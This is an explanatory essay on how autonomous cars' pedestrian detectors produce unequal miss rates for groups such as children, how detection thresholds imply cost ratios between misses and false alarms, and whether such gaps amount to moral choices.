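# Unequal perception errors in autonomous systems and the moral trade-offs they imply

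## How a machine detects people and how its errors are counted

A self-driving car relies on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn light, laser echoes and radio waves into a list of nearby objects, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Every perception system makes errors. It can overlook a person in the road, or report a person where there is only a shadow or a signpost. If it overlooks members of one group more often than members of another, the first group faces more danger, and the engineers who built the system may never have discussed or chosen that difference.

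Suppose such a car approaches a crossing at dusk, at 40 km/h, as an adult and a six-year-old step off the kerb together. The child appears much shorter than the adult in the camera image. The software registers the adult at once and the child half a second later, when the car has come five and a half metres closer. The car brakes for the adult, and both people get across. If the child had been alone, the car would have braked later. Is a difference like this, repeated over millions of crossings, only a technical shortcoming, or does it amount to a judgment about how much each person's safety counts? If it is a judgment, who made it, and how could anyone find and challenge it? Answering these questions requires knowing what happens between the sensor and the brake.

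### From the sensor to the brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each module passes its result to the next.

Cameras supply colour and fine detail but depend on the light that a scene reflects. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional outline of whatever they hit, by day or night. Radar measures distance and speed in any light and works through the rain, fog or dust that can blind a camera, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi operator Waymo. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation vehicle. Overlapping sensors give the first chance to correct a miss, because a child too dim for the camera at dusk may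 still stand out clearly in the lidar data. Tesla's robotaxi lacks this backup because it uses cameras alone, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note.

The detector is a model that marks each object it finds with a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Many of these boxes are spurious, so the software keeps only detections that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps an adult who scores 0.85 but ignores a child who scores 0.45, even though the detector found something in the right place. A threshold of 0.4 would keep the child but also let through more false detections, so any threshold implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) points out that the same person's score can also shift with operating conditions such as weather and light, so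 a correct detection can receive too little confidence and a wrong one too much.

A detector of this kind processes one frame at a time. A tracker then links the frames and repairs many misses. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The tracker predicts the next position of every object it is already tracking, typically assuming constant speed. It compares the predicted boxes with the newly detected ones and pairs those that overlap best. If a tracked object has no match, the tracker continues its track from predictions alone for a set number of frames; *ByteTrackV2* (2023) gives 30 as an example. Its predecessor, *ByteTrack* (2021), used low-scoring boxes as well, provided they lay where an existing track predicted an object.

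All of this helps people who already have a track, but starting a new one is harder. Yang and colleagues explain that, to suppress ghosts, designers often require a higher score to open a track than to continue one, and require detections in several consecutive frames before treating the track as valid. The detector can therefore briefly miss an adult who has been tracked since 60 metres away without consequence, but a child whose score hovers around the threshold may never get a track, so the tracker has nothing to carry forward.

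The prediction module forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the control layer turns the plan into steering and braking. In the classical design, these later modules work from the list of objects and do not use the image. They can compensate for a late detection by braking harder if enough road remains, but they cannot respond to a person who is missing from the list.

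Newer systems divide the work into fewer separate steps. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, replaced the whole sequence from camera input to vehicle control with a single neural network. Waymo has also moved from many specialised modules to a few large models, though Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and still produces explicit objects. A separate layer in the car checks each proposed path before the car follows it. This check can catch a planner's mistake, but it can stop a path that leads into a pedestrian only if it receives some information about the pedestrian. A single network that does everything can also miss a person, but the miss is harder to count because the network may not produce boxes that can be checked, and the only sign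 of the error may be that the car did not slow down.

### From a missed frame to a collision

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many frames a system could miss before a crash became possible. They considered a car with a top speed of 40 km/h, a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second, and a stopped vehicle ahead. Their tracker dropped an object after nine missed frames in a row. Physical modelling and simulation showed that, in the worst case, the car then had to go without braking for 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, before it could crash. A crash therefore required at least 14 missed frames, and even 14 could be harmless if they came in separate groups that the tracker bridged. The nine-frame allowance applies only to objects that are already being tracked, so it does not protect a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van.

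Salay and colleagues warn that a detector's errors are often not independent from one frame to the next. If they were, a detector with a miss rate of 20% per frame would have a 0.2 to the power of 14 chance of missing someone fourteen times in a row, which is less than two in ten billion. Errors caused by rain may come and go at random between frames, but an error caused by the reflectance of a car's surface recurs for as long as that car is in view. The same applies to people. A child is short in every frame, and a coat that blends into the background at dusk does so throughout the approach. For such a person, the fourteenth miss may be almost as likely as the first. Two groups with the same miss rate per frame can therefore face quite different risks if one group's misses are scattered and the other's are concentrated on a few people whom the detector loses for seconds at a time.

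Simulations support the point about duration. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) reports tests in which the open-source driving software Apollo received artificial perception errors in a simulator. When the car followed another vehicle, the share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the software detected that vehicle, up to about 75%, and then stayed flat. The length of the gaps in detection mattered far more. In another test, a pedestrian walked across the car's path. The simulated detector found the pedestrian in every frame, a miss rate of zero, but the tracker kept treating the same person as a new object. As the chance of this error approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the paths would cross and did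 not brake.

The seriousness of an error also depends on where it occurs. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, observe that standard scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane the same as a missed vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They measured each miss by the hardest braking it would have required and each false alarm by the speed the vehicle would have lost. Depending on the system and dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. They tested only the detection of cars and trucks, so the share could be different for people at a crossing, who are about to enter the road.

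A false alarm can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, while a miss can keep it from braking when it should (*MTBF Model for AVs*, 2022). In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples, a phantom object stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds, and the needless braking slowed the car by a total of about 26 km/h.

Error counts still have some use. A high miss rate for one group is a reason to look for long gaps in the detection of people in that group, and a person the detector never finds is in danger whatever the tracker does. But nobody can work out the number of injuries from a miss rate.

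### The basic measures

A miss, or false negative, is a real person whom the system does not detect. A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection where there is no person. The miss rate is the share of real people in a test set whom the detector misses:

miss rate = people missed ÷ (people detected + people missed)

To apply the formula, testers need a rule for when a machine's box counts as a detection. They divide the area it shares with a box that a human drew around the person by the total area the two boxes cover. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, an audit of eight pedestrian detectors, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) follow the usual convention and count a person as detected if this overlap exceeds 50%.

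Under the overlap rule, the same position error is more likely to make a small person count as missed. If an adult's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detected box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together. The overlap is 60%, so the adult counts as found. For a child with a box of 20 by 50 pixels, the same error leaves 500 shared pixels out of 1,500. That overlap is 33%, so the child counts as missed, although a car might well have braked in both cases. Piazzoni and colleagues make the related objection that a car can often still respond safely despite a position error, so box overlap is a poor test of whether a detection was good enough for driving.

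Many papers report average precision instead of a miss rate. To compute it, testers lower the threshold step by step. At each step they record what share of the detector's boxes are real people (precision) and what share of the real people it has found (recall, which is one minus the miss rate). They then average the precision over the whole range of recall. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) uses two common versions: AP50 accepts a box at 50% overlap, and AP75 requires 75%. The adult in the example above would count as detected under AP50 but not under AP75. Average precision is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on one threshold. But a car on the road runs at a particular threshold, and the miss rate at that threshold is more informative about how it will perform.

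A group gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. The invented test below shows why it should be reported separately.

| Group | People in the test | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Children | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 70 | 6.4% |

The overall miss rate of 6.4% is close to the adult rate because ten in every eleven people in the test are adults, so it hides the 15-point gap between adults and children. Real test sets can be more lopsided. Li and colleagues had 19,524 labelled adults and 591 children, and at the same two miss rates their overall rate would have been 5.4%. The overall rate can even improve while detection of the smaller group gets worse. If a software update halved the adult misses to 25 and doubled the child misses to 40, the overall rate in the table would fall to 5.9%, and a developer who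 watched only that number would think the system had improved. Disaggregated evaluation avoids this problem by reporting the results for each group separately.

Miss rates are also less certain for small groups. With 20 misses among 100 children, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 28%, compared with about 3.6% to 6.4% for the adults. The gap between groups also depends on the confidence threshold at which it is measured. Partly for this reason, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), which compared pedestrians by pose and by which parts of the body were hidden, calculated gaps at various thresholds.

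Testers cannot split false alarms between groups in the same way, because a false alarm has no real person behind it whose age could be recorded. Li and colleagues also labelled only the people who were clearly visible, so some apparent false alarms may be real pedestrians without a label. Audits of this kind therefore compare misses and do not measure the false-alarm side of the trade-off.

### How testers assign people to groups

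Street images do not record pedestrians' age or sex, so people have to judge both from appearance. In the audit by Li and colleagues, two annotators independently labeled each pedestrian as male or female and as child or adult, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators' agreement was between 0.80 and 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but both annotators could still make the same mistake, such as labeling a short adult in a hooded jacket as a child.

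Labeling mistakes like these matter most for the smaller group. If annotators mistook 20 of the 1,000 adults in the table for children, and the detector missed those adults at the usual 5% rate, the measured miss rate for "children" would drop from 20% to 17.5%. The mistakes could also raise the measured rate, because adults mistaken for children are likely to look small, and the detector may have more trouble detecting them.

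To label skin tone, Wilson and colleagues used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist introduced to predict how readily skin burns in the sun. They merged its six types into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, and accepted a label if two of three crowd workers agreed on it. In a first trial, even a single annotator labeled the same image differently at different times. They blamed this largely on tiny image crops, and then kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Li and colleagues set a similar filter for age and gender, keeping only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing hidden. These filters make the labels more reliable, but they also remove the distant and half-hidden pedestrians who are hardest to detect.

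*FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing image models on different groups of people, rejects the Fitzpatrick scale as unreliable for labelling images and too coarse for darker skin. It uses the ten-tone Monk scale instead and lets three annotators each choose several tones, since lighting can change how dark a person appears. It also records "perceived gender presentation", because nobody can determine gender from a picture alone. Even with a better scale, annotators can differ in what they judge. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to rate the skin tone visible in the image, while some dermatologists tried to infer the tone of skin under the clothing. *Skin Deep* (2023) suggests that annotators may agree less when they see patches of skin without a face, because they have less context. Annotators often have this problem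 with pedestrians seen at dusk from the side or from behind.

Skin tone as it appears in the image is arguably the right thing to measure when testing a detector, which has only pixels to work from, but it is the wrong measure for a claim about how a car treats Black pedestrians. *FACET* warns against using perceived skin tone as a proxy for race or ethnicity. The labels "child" and "adult" have less of this problem, though they still record how old a person looked to whoever labeled the photograph.

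## What a detection threshold implies about the cost of missing a person

An autonomous car cannot wait for certainty that an object ahead is a person, so its designers have to choose how probable this must be before the car brakes. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a person compared with braking unnecessarily. Decision theory gives a formula for calculating this threshold. The same formula can be used in reverse to calculate how much worse missing a person would have to be to justify a given threshold.

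### From costs to a threshold

The general rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. An option's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Costs need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

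Suppose the detector has drawn a box ahead of the car, and let p be the probability that the box contains a person. If the car drives on and someone is there, it has made a miss, which costs C_miss. If it brakes and nobody is there, it has made a false alarm, which costs C_false. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is therefore right when

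p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold t above which the car should brake:

t = C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

This assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, although braking for a real person can hurt someone, for instance if the car behind fails to stop. Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that subtracting the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the error changes no decision, so we can keep the assumption and read C_miss as the extra harm of driving on compared with braking.

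Doubling both costs leaves the threshold where it was, so only their ratio matters. Rearranging the formula gives the implied cost ratio, which is how many times worse a miss than a false alarm would have to be for the chosen threshold to be right:

C_miss ÷ C_false = (1 − t) ÷ t

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

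A threshold of 0.5 is right only if missing a person is exactly as bad as braking for nothing. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use this value. With a threshold of 0.1, the car brakes for some objects that have only a 10% chance of being a person. This can be sensible, and Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that has good reason to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

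A bank that screens for fraud is liable for the fraud it lets through and risks losing customers it wrongly refuses, so it bears much of both costs. An autonomous vehicle's misses harm pedestrians, while its false alarms harm passengers and the drivers behind through sudden stops and rear-end collisions. Raising the detection threshold therefore moves risk from people in vehicles to people on foot, and the implied cost ratio compares harms to different people.

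### When the same score means different things

The formula needs a true probability, but a detector supplies only a score. The two match if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are real. Ling and Sheng stress that such thresholds depend on accurate probabilities. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) write in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that most modern detectors are not well calibrated.

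Poor calibration can affect one group more than another. Suppose a detector is underconfident about small figures, so that a score of 0.5 means a true probability of 0.5 for adults but 0.8 for children. With a score threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for an adult when the true probability reaches 0.5, but for a child only when it reaches 0.8. This threshold would be right only if missing an adult were as bad as braking for nothing and missing a child were a quarter as bad (0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25). The designers may not have believed this and may simply have applied one threshold to scores that mean different things for adults and children.

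Something similar happens in real detectors. Gilg and colleagues sorted one model's detections by box size and found that the same score corresponded to different probabilities for small and large boxes, including boxes labelled "person". Kassem Sbeyti and Klein (2026), in *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, found that correctly detected objects often scored only 0.3 to 0.6 if they were far away. In a set of aerial images, more than 80% of distant detections with a score of 0.5 were real, close to the invented figure for children. Neither study sorted people by age, though, and a child near the car can fill as many pixels as an adult further off. The results make it plausible that detectors are underconfident about children, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

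This kind of gap is easy to repair. Gilg and colleagues recalibrated the scores separately for three ranges of box size, and the detector's average precision rose slightly, from 40.1 to 40.4. Their first, cruder attempt had lowered it to 35.7. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein kept the scores unchanged and varied the threshold with distance. They derived this from the same cost rule, which implies that if the relation between score and probability changes with distance, the best threshold must change too, even when the costs stay fixed. In their best case, the new thresholds recovered 95 real objects for every false detection they added.

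No threshold can recover a person for whom the detector produced no box. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein put objects that scored below 0.1 in the same category, because nearly all boxes with such low scores are false, and they found these losses concentrated among distant objects. The implied cost ratio describes only how a system treats the boxes it produces, so it does not account for the part of the miss rate that comes from people without one.

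### When accurate scores still leave a gap

A group can also have a higher miss rate when every score is accurate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector with a threshold of 0.1 is tested on 100 adults and 100 children. It gives high scores to 98 of the adults and 80 of the children. The other two adults look so unclear that their boxes score 0.05, as do the boxes of 38 signposts and other adult-sized objects. That score is correct, because 2 of the 40 boxes, or 5%, contain a person. The other 20 children also score 0.05, along with 380 bins, bags and other child-sized objects, and 20 in 400 is again 5%. All these boxes fall below the threshold, so the detector misses 2% of the adults and 20% of the children.

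| | People in the test | People scored 0.05 | Other objects scored 0.05 | Miss rate | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100 | 2 | 38 | 2% | 9 |
| Children | 100 | 20 | 380 | 20% | 9 |

The car ignores all 440 of these boxes, and it misses children at ten times the rate of adults, even though it applies the same standard to both. Braking for the unclear boxes would cause 19 false alarms for each person found, whether child or adult, which is more than the 9 that the ratio allows. The miss rates differ because the detector's scores are worse at separating children from objects that are not people.

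*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) distinguishes between the calibration of models that score people and their ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. A model can do equally well on both in two groups and still have unequal error rates. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the scores were calibrated and separated positives from negatives equally well in both groups, but positives were more common in group A. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the model missed 28.2% of the positives in group A and 52.6% of those in group B.

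The equivalent for a car would be a street with more child-sized clutter than adult-sized clutter. A small unclear shape would then be less likely to be a person than a large one, so an accurate detector would have to give it a lower score.

Miss rates alone therefore cannot show whether a system gives less weight to one group's safety. If a detector can easily distinguish one group from the background but gives its members scores that are too low, the two effects can cancel out in the miss rate. Audits that compare only miss rates, such as the one by Li and colleagues, can establish that a group faces more errors, but not which of these mechanisms is responsible. To determine that, testers also need to know how often boxes with a given score actually contain a person.

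### Why a false alarm has no age or skin tone

Testers cannot check calibration by age directly because false detections have no age, so there is no way to tell which of the false detections scored 0.5 should be counted with the children's detections. *FACET* considers a partial solution, which is to give a false detection the characteristics of the real person in the same photograph, but this fails when the photograph contains several people.

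The same difficulty rules out some common measures of fairness. "Equalized odds" requires two groups to have the same miss rate and the same false-positive rate. Khoshkdahan et al. and Li et al. omit a related measure, the average odds difference, because it requires false positives for each group. They instead use "equal opportunity", which compares only how often the detector finds real people in each group.

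A false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that a system wrongly marks as positive. Detectors have no ordinary false-positive rate, even for people as a whole, because an image contains an arbitrary number of places with no object, as Gilg and colleagues note. Testers usually report false positives per image instead, or the share of detections that are false.

They can still check calibration by a property that every box has, whether the detection is true or false, such as its height or distance from the car. The example above therefore counts "child-sized objects". Box size is an imperfect stand-in for age, but it can be measured for a bin as well as for a child.

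### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often take two results to mean that no system can treat groups equally in every respect. Both grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, truly positive people get the same average score in both groups, and so do truly negative people. They prove that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positives. A system can come close to meeting all three only when one of these exceptions nearly holds.

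The reason is that the scores in a calibrated group add up to the number of positives, so any points given to negatives are missing from the positives. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows this relationship as a pair of lines on a graph. Take a group of 100 people with 50 positives. If the negatives average 0.2, they hold 10 points in total, and the 50 positives fall short of a perfect score by an average of 0.2 each. In a group of 100 with only 20 positives, negatives who average 0.2 hold 16 points, and the positives fall short by an average of 0.8 each. Calibration therefore forces the positives to average 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, even though the negatives have the same average in both.

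Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for decisions made at a threshold. She links the false-positive rate (FPR) and the miss rate (FNR) to the base rate b and to the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who really are positive:

FPR = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a score had a predictive value of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups, the formula would give a false-positive rate of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. No choice of threshold can remove the imbalance as long as the predictive values are equal and the base rates differ.

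Neither theorem rules out equal miss rates for pedestrians. Both concern systems that sort people, where the negatives are also people and belong to groups. For example, a high score harms a defendant who would not have reoffended. In pedestrian detection the negatives are shadows and signposts, which have no age, so there is no false-positive rate by age to equalise. If testers use box size in place of age, the arithmetic applies again, because shadows and signposts have sizes, and false alarms may be more common among small objects than among large ones. This would not be unfair to children, because false alarms harm the people in the cars. The theorems do apply when an AI system's positives and negatives are all people, as when it flags some customers as fraudsters and clears others.

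Even in those cases, Pleiss and colleagues show that calibration is compatible with equality in one type of error, such as misses. However, they also show that any method that achieves both does no better than randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions.

### What equal miss rates would cost

The simplest way to close the gap in the example is to lower the threshold for child-sized boxes to just below 0.05. The car would then brake for all 400 unclear ones, detecting the 20 children it had missed but adding 380 false alarms. The implied cost ratio would be just over 19 for child-sized boxes and still 9 for adult-sized ones, so the system would treat a missed child as more than twice as bad as a missed adult. By the original ratio of 9, detecting 20 children is worth only 180 false alarms, so the change would do more harm than good.

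The simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has the same pattern. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced its miss rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, slightly below group A's. Group B's false-positive rate rose from 9.3% to 26.9%, and its implied cost ratio rose from 1 to 2.3.

There are other ways to close the gap. The table compares three of them with the starting point, assuming that no other boxes score between 0.05 and 0.1.

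| Design | Adults missed | Children missed | Added false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.1 for all boxes | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Just below 0.05 for child-sized boxes only | 2 | 0 | 380 |
| Just below 0.05 for all boxes | 0 | 0 | 418 |
| Threshold of 0.1, with better information about child-sized boxes | 2 | 2 | 22 |

Lowering the threshold for everyone produces only 38 more false alarms than lowering it for child-sized boxes alone, and it does not require giving children special weight. Anyone who thinks missing a person is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer lowering it for everyone. People who object to the gap may therefore be objecting to the ratio of 9, which is too low for adults as well, though most of the resulting harm falls on children.

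The last row shows the case where another sensor, such as lidar, can sort the 400 unclear child-sized boxes into two groups. One group contains 18 children and 22 objects, so its boxes now score 0.45. The other contains 2 children and 358 objects, so its boxes score less than 0.01. At the old threshold, the miss rate for children falls to 2%, the same as for adults, and the implied cost ratio remains 9 for both.

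For decisions about people, *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) recommends collecting more information on some cases rather than withholding it, which is the method Pleiss and colleagues analyse. Pleiss and colleagues assume that nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-off group. The best way to keep the scores calibrated and equalise one error rate is then to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-off group with that group's average. This is levelling down, and Pleiss and colleagues call the finding unsettling. Applied to the car, it would mean missing about 18 more adults in every 100 without detecting any more children. The 2018 paper reports lower error rates for both groups when a system gathers information selectively, using the same total amount of information.

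### Where the cost model breaks down

The implied cost ratio is the ratio that would make a threshold right, but it is not evidence that anyone had that ratio in mind. Thresholds often come from convention. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that common evaluations of detectors fix them at values such as 0.3 or 0.5, and *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives 0.5 as an example of what users choose for deployment.

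Another habit is to pick the threshold with the best benchmark score. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026), a study of microscope images, describes this as the conventional procedure for the widely used YOLO detectors. The score is F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 in that study changed F1 only from 96.6% to 96.5%, but it doubled the implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, from 19 to 39. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) tested four models on the same plant-detection task and found the best F1 at thresholds of 0.41, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.10. Taken literally, these thresholds imply cost ratios from 1.4 to 9, although the task and the researchers' priorities were the same throughout. The ratios differ because the models use different scales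 for their scores.

Pedestrian detectors differ in the same way. At a threshold of 0.5, the Cascade R-CNN detector tested by Khoshkdahan and colleagues missed 8% of pedestrians, and the ALFNet detector missed 44%. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 added 5 percentage points to Cascade R-CNN's miss rate and 27 to ALFNet's. An implied cost ratio means little until someone has checked how reliable the detector's scores are under the conditions in which the car will drive. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises two earlier methods because their developers tuned thresholds once, on data resembling the training data, and then used them in changed conditions such as fog. The threshold is also only the last point at which developers can weight one kind of error against the other. Wilson and colleagues remark that the choice of what to optimise in training already "tacitly weights"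 false positives against misses.

The formula also assumes that all misses are equally serious. In Elkan's bank example, the loss from a fraudulent payment grows with its size, while the cost of annoying an honest customer stays at about $20. On his figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 4%, but a $50 payment only if it exceeds 23%. For a car, the stakes depend on speed and distance. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that false alarms differ in seriousness too, because a false detection in an empty part of the scene disrupts driving more than a second box around a real pedestrian. They calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop. They then look for the highest threshold at which a detector still finds every clearly visible pedestrian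 within that distance, which requires no cost ratio.

The detector's threshold applies to single frames. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes how a tracker can combine the scores from successive frames into an "existence score" and drop objects whose existence score falls too low. A ratio of 9 at the detector therefore does not mean that the designers accepted one collision to avoid nine needless stops.

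Finally, a car can ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard or driving on. Suppose that a needless emergency stop costs 1 unit and a missed person costs 9, as before. Easing off costs only 0.1 units if nobody is there, and it prevents half the harm if somebody is. To minimize expected cost, the car should ease off once the probability of a person exceeds about 2%, and brake hard only above about 17%. It would then slow down for the 20 children and 2 adults whose boxes scored 0.05, even though the costs of a needless stop and a missed person have not changed. A system that discards every box scoring below 0.1 before it reaches the planner cannot slow down for them.

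## Whether an unequal error rate is a moral choice if nobody made it

Nobody who built the detector in the earlier example decided that it should miss one child in five and one adult in fifty. They set a threshold of 0.1 for every box and used the scores they had. It may seem odd to call the result a choice at all, let alone a moral one. Still, there is an argument that someone has to answer for it:

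1. Any system that acts on uncertain sensor data will make some errors.
2. The system's design affects which people bear those errors.
3. The developers could find out how the errors fall, and could do something to change it.
4. Releasing the system while able to find this out is a choice, and someone is answerable for it.

If all four premises are true of a system, someone is answerable for the gap in its error rates between groups, even if nobody intended it. Being answerable means owing the people at risk a justification. There may be a good one, so the argument does not prove that the gap is wrong.

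### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make ethical judgments as part of their scientific work. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

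A car's software does something similar when it discards a box, because the car then proceeds as if nobody were there. The implied cost ratio is one way to express how bad that would be if someone were there.

The decision to release a car rests on another uncertain hypothesis, that its detector is good enough at detecting children. Suppose the detector finds all 30 children in a test set. A detector that misses one child in ten would still do this about 4% of the time. Whether 30 children are enough depends on what happens if the developers are wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's reasoning to such test results. It discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes in which the models scored poorly. If researchers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, public policy could become less effective. The opposite mistake could inflate expectations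 of algorithmic policies and harm the people they were supposed to help.

Some philosophers argued against Rudner that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed and tries to rebuild it. The dispute matters less for cars, since a car also has to act on the probabilities it calculates. A company that sells only the detector can come closer to neutrality by passing on every confidence score, but its model still determines which objects get a bounding box.

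Rudner did not claim that scientists consciously make a value judgment at some identifiable moment. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously faced that question. His argument can therefore show that setting a threshold calls for a value judgment, but not that anyone made one or deserves blame for failing to. Whether developers deserve blame depends on what they could have known and done.

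Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to choices made long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Researchers usually take their level of statistical significance from the tradition of their field or from a software package, much as developers inherit a detection threshold of 0.5. Another of her examples is closer to a gap in error rates between groups. In a study published in 1978, Dow Chemical toxicologists gave female rats different doses of dioxin, and pathologists checked slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Two later evaluations of the same slides produced different counts. In the last evaluation, in 1990, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote.

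Suppose a pathologist treats every borderline growth as harmless. Most of the borderline slides came from rats on the two higher doses of dioxin, so this habit makes dioxin look safer than it is. If borderline slides were equally common among dosed and undosed rats, the habit would barely affect the comparison between them. Douglas argues that a pathologist who can foresee that the habit will skew the results has to take this into account. A low-scoring box is a borderline case too. If children have more of these boxes than adults, a rule that discards all such boxes has a foreseeable effect on children, and applying the same rule to everybody does not excuse that effect.

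### How ordinary driving distributes risk

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has often centred on trolley problems, in which a car with failed brakes must kill either the pedestrians ahead or its own passenger. A car that overlooks a child because of a perception error makes no such trade-off, because it has no record that the child exists.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that everyday situations, such as crosswalks, raise the hard questions and that extreme ones are a distraction. Trolley cases are also unusual because the car must be unable to avoid a crash but still have enough control to choose whom to hit. A serious failure or a very late sighting tends to take away that control too. Cars make ordinary driving decisions all the time, so even a tiny difference in risk adds up.

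Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that if a traffic situation occurs millions of times, some accidents will be unavoidable in the aggregate. They credit this "statistical trolley" to Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, illustrate it with a car in the middle lane between a truck and a cyclist. The more room the car gives one of them, the more risk it shifts to the other. They then imagine two driving programs that each reduce deaths from 100 to 20:

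| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Neither program ever has to choose a victim, yet someone has to choose between the programs.

Engineers already work on rules that shift risk in this way. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a patent for a vehicle that, when it is between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. The rule is meant only to improve overall safety, but small-car drivers end up with more of the risk even if nobody wishes them harm.

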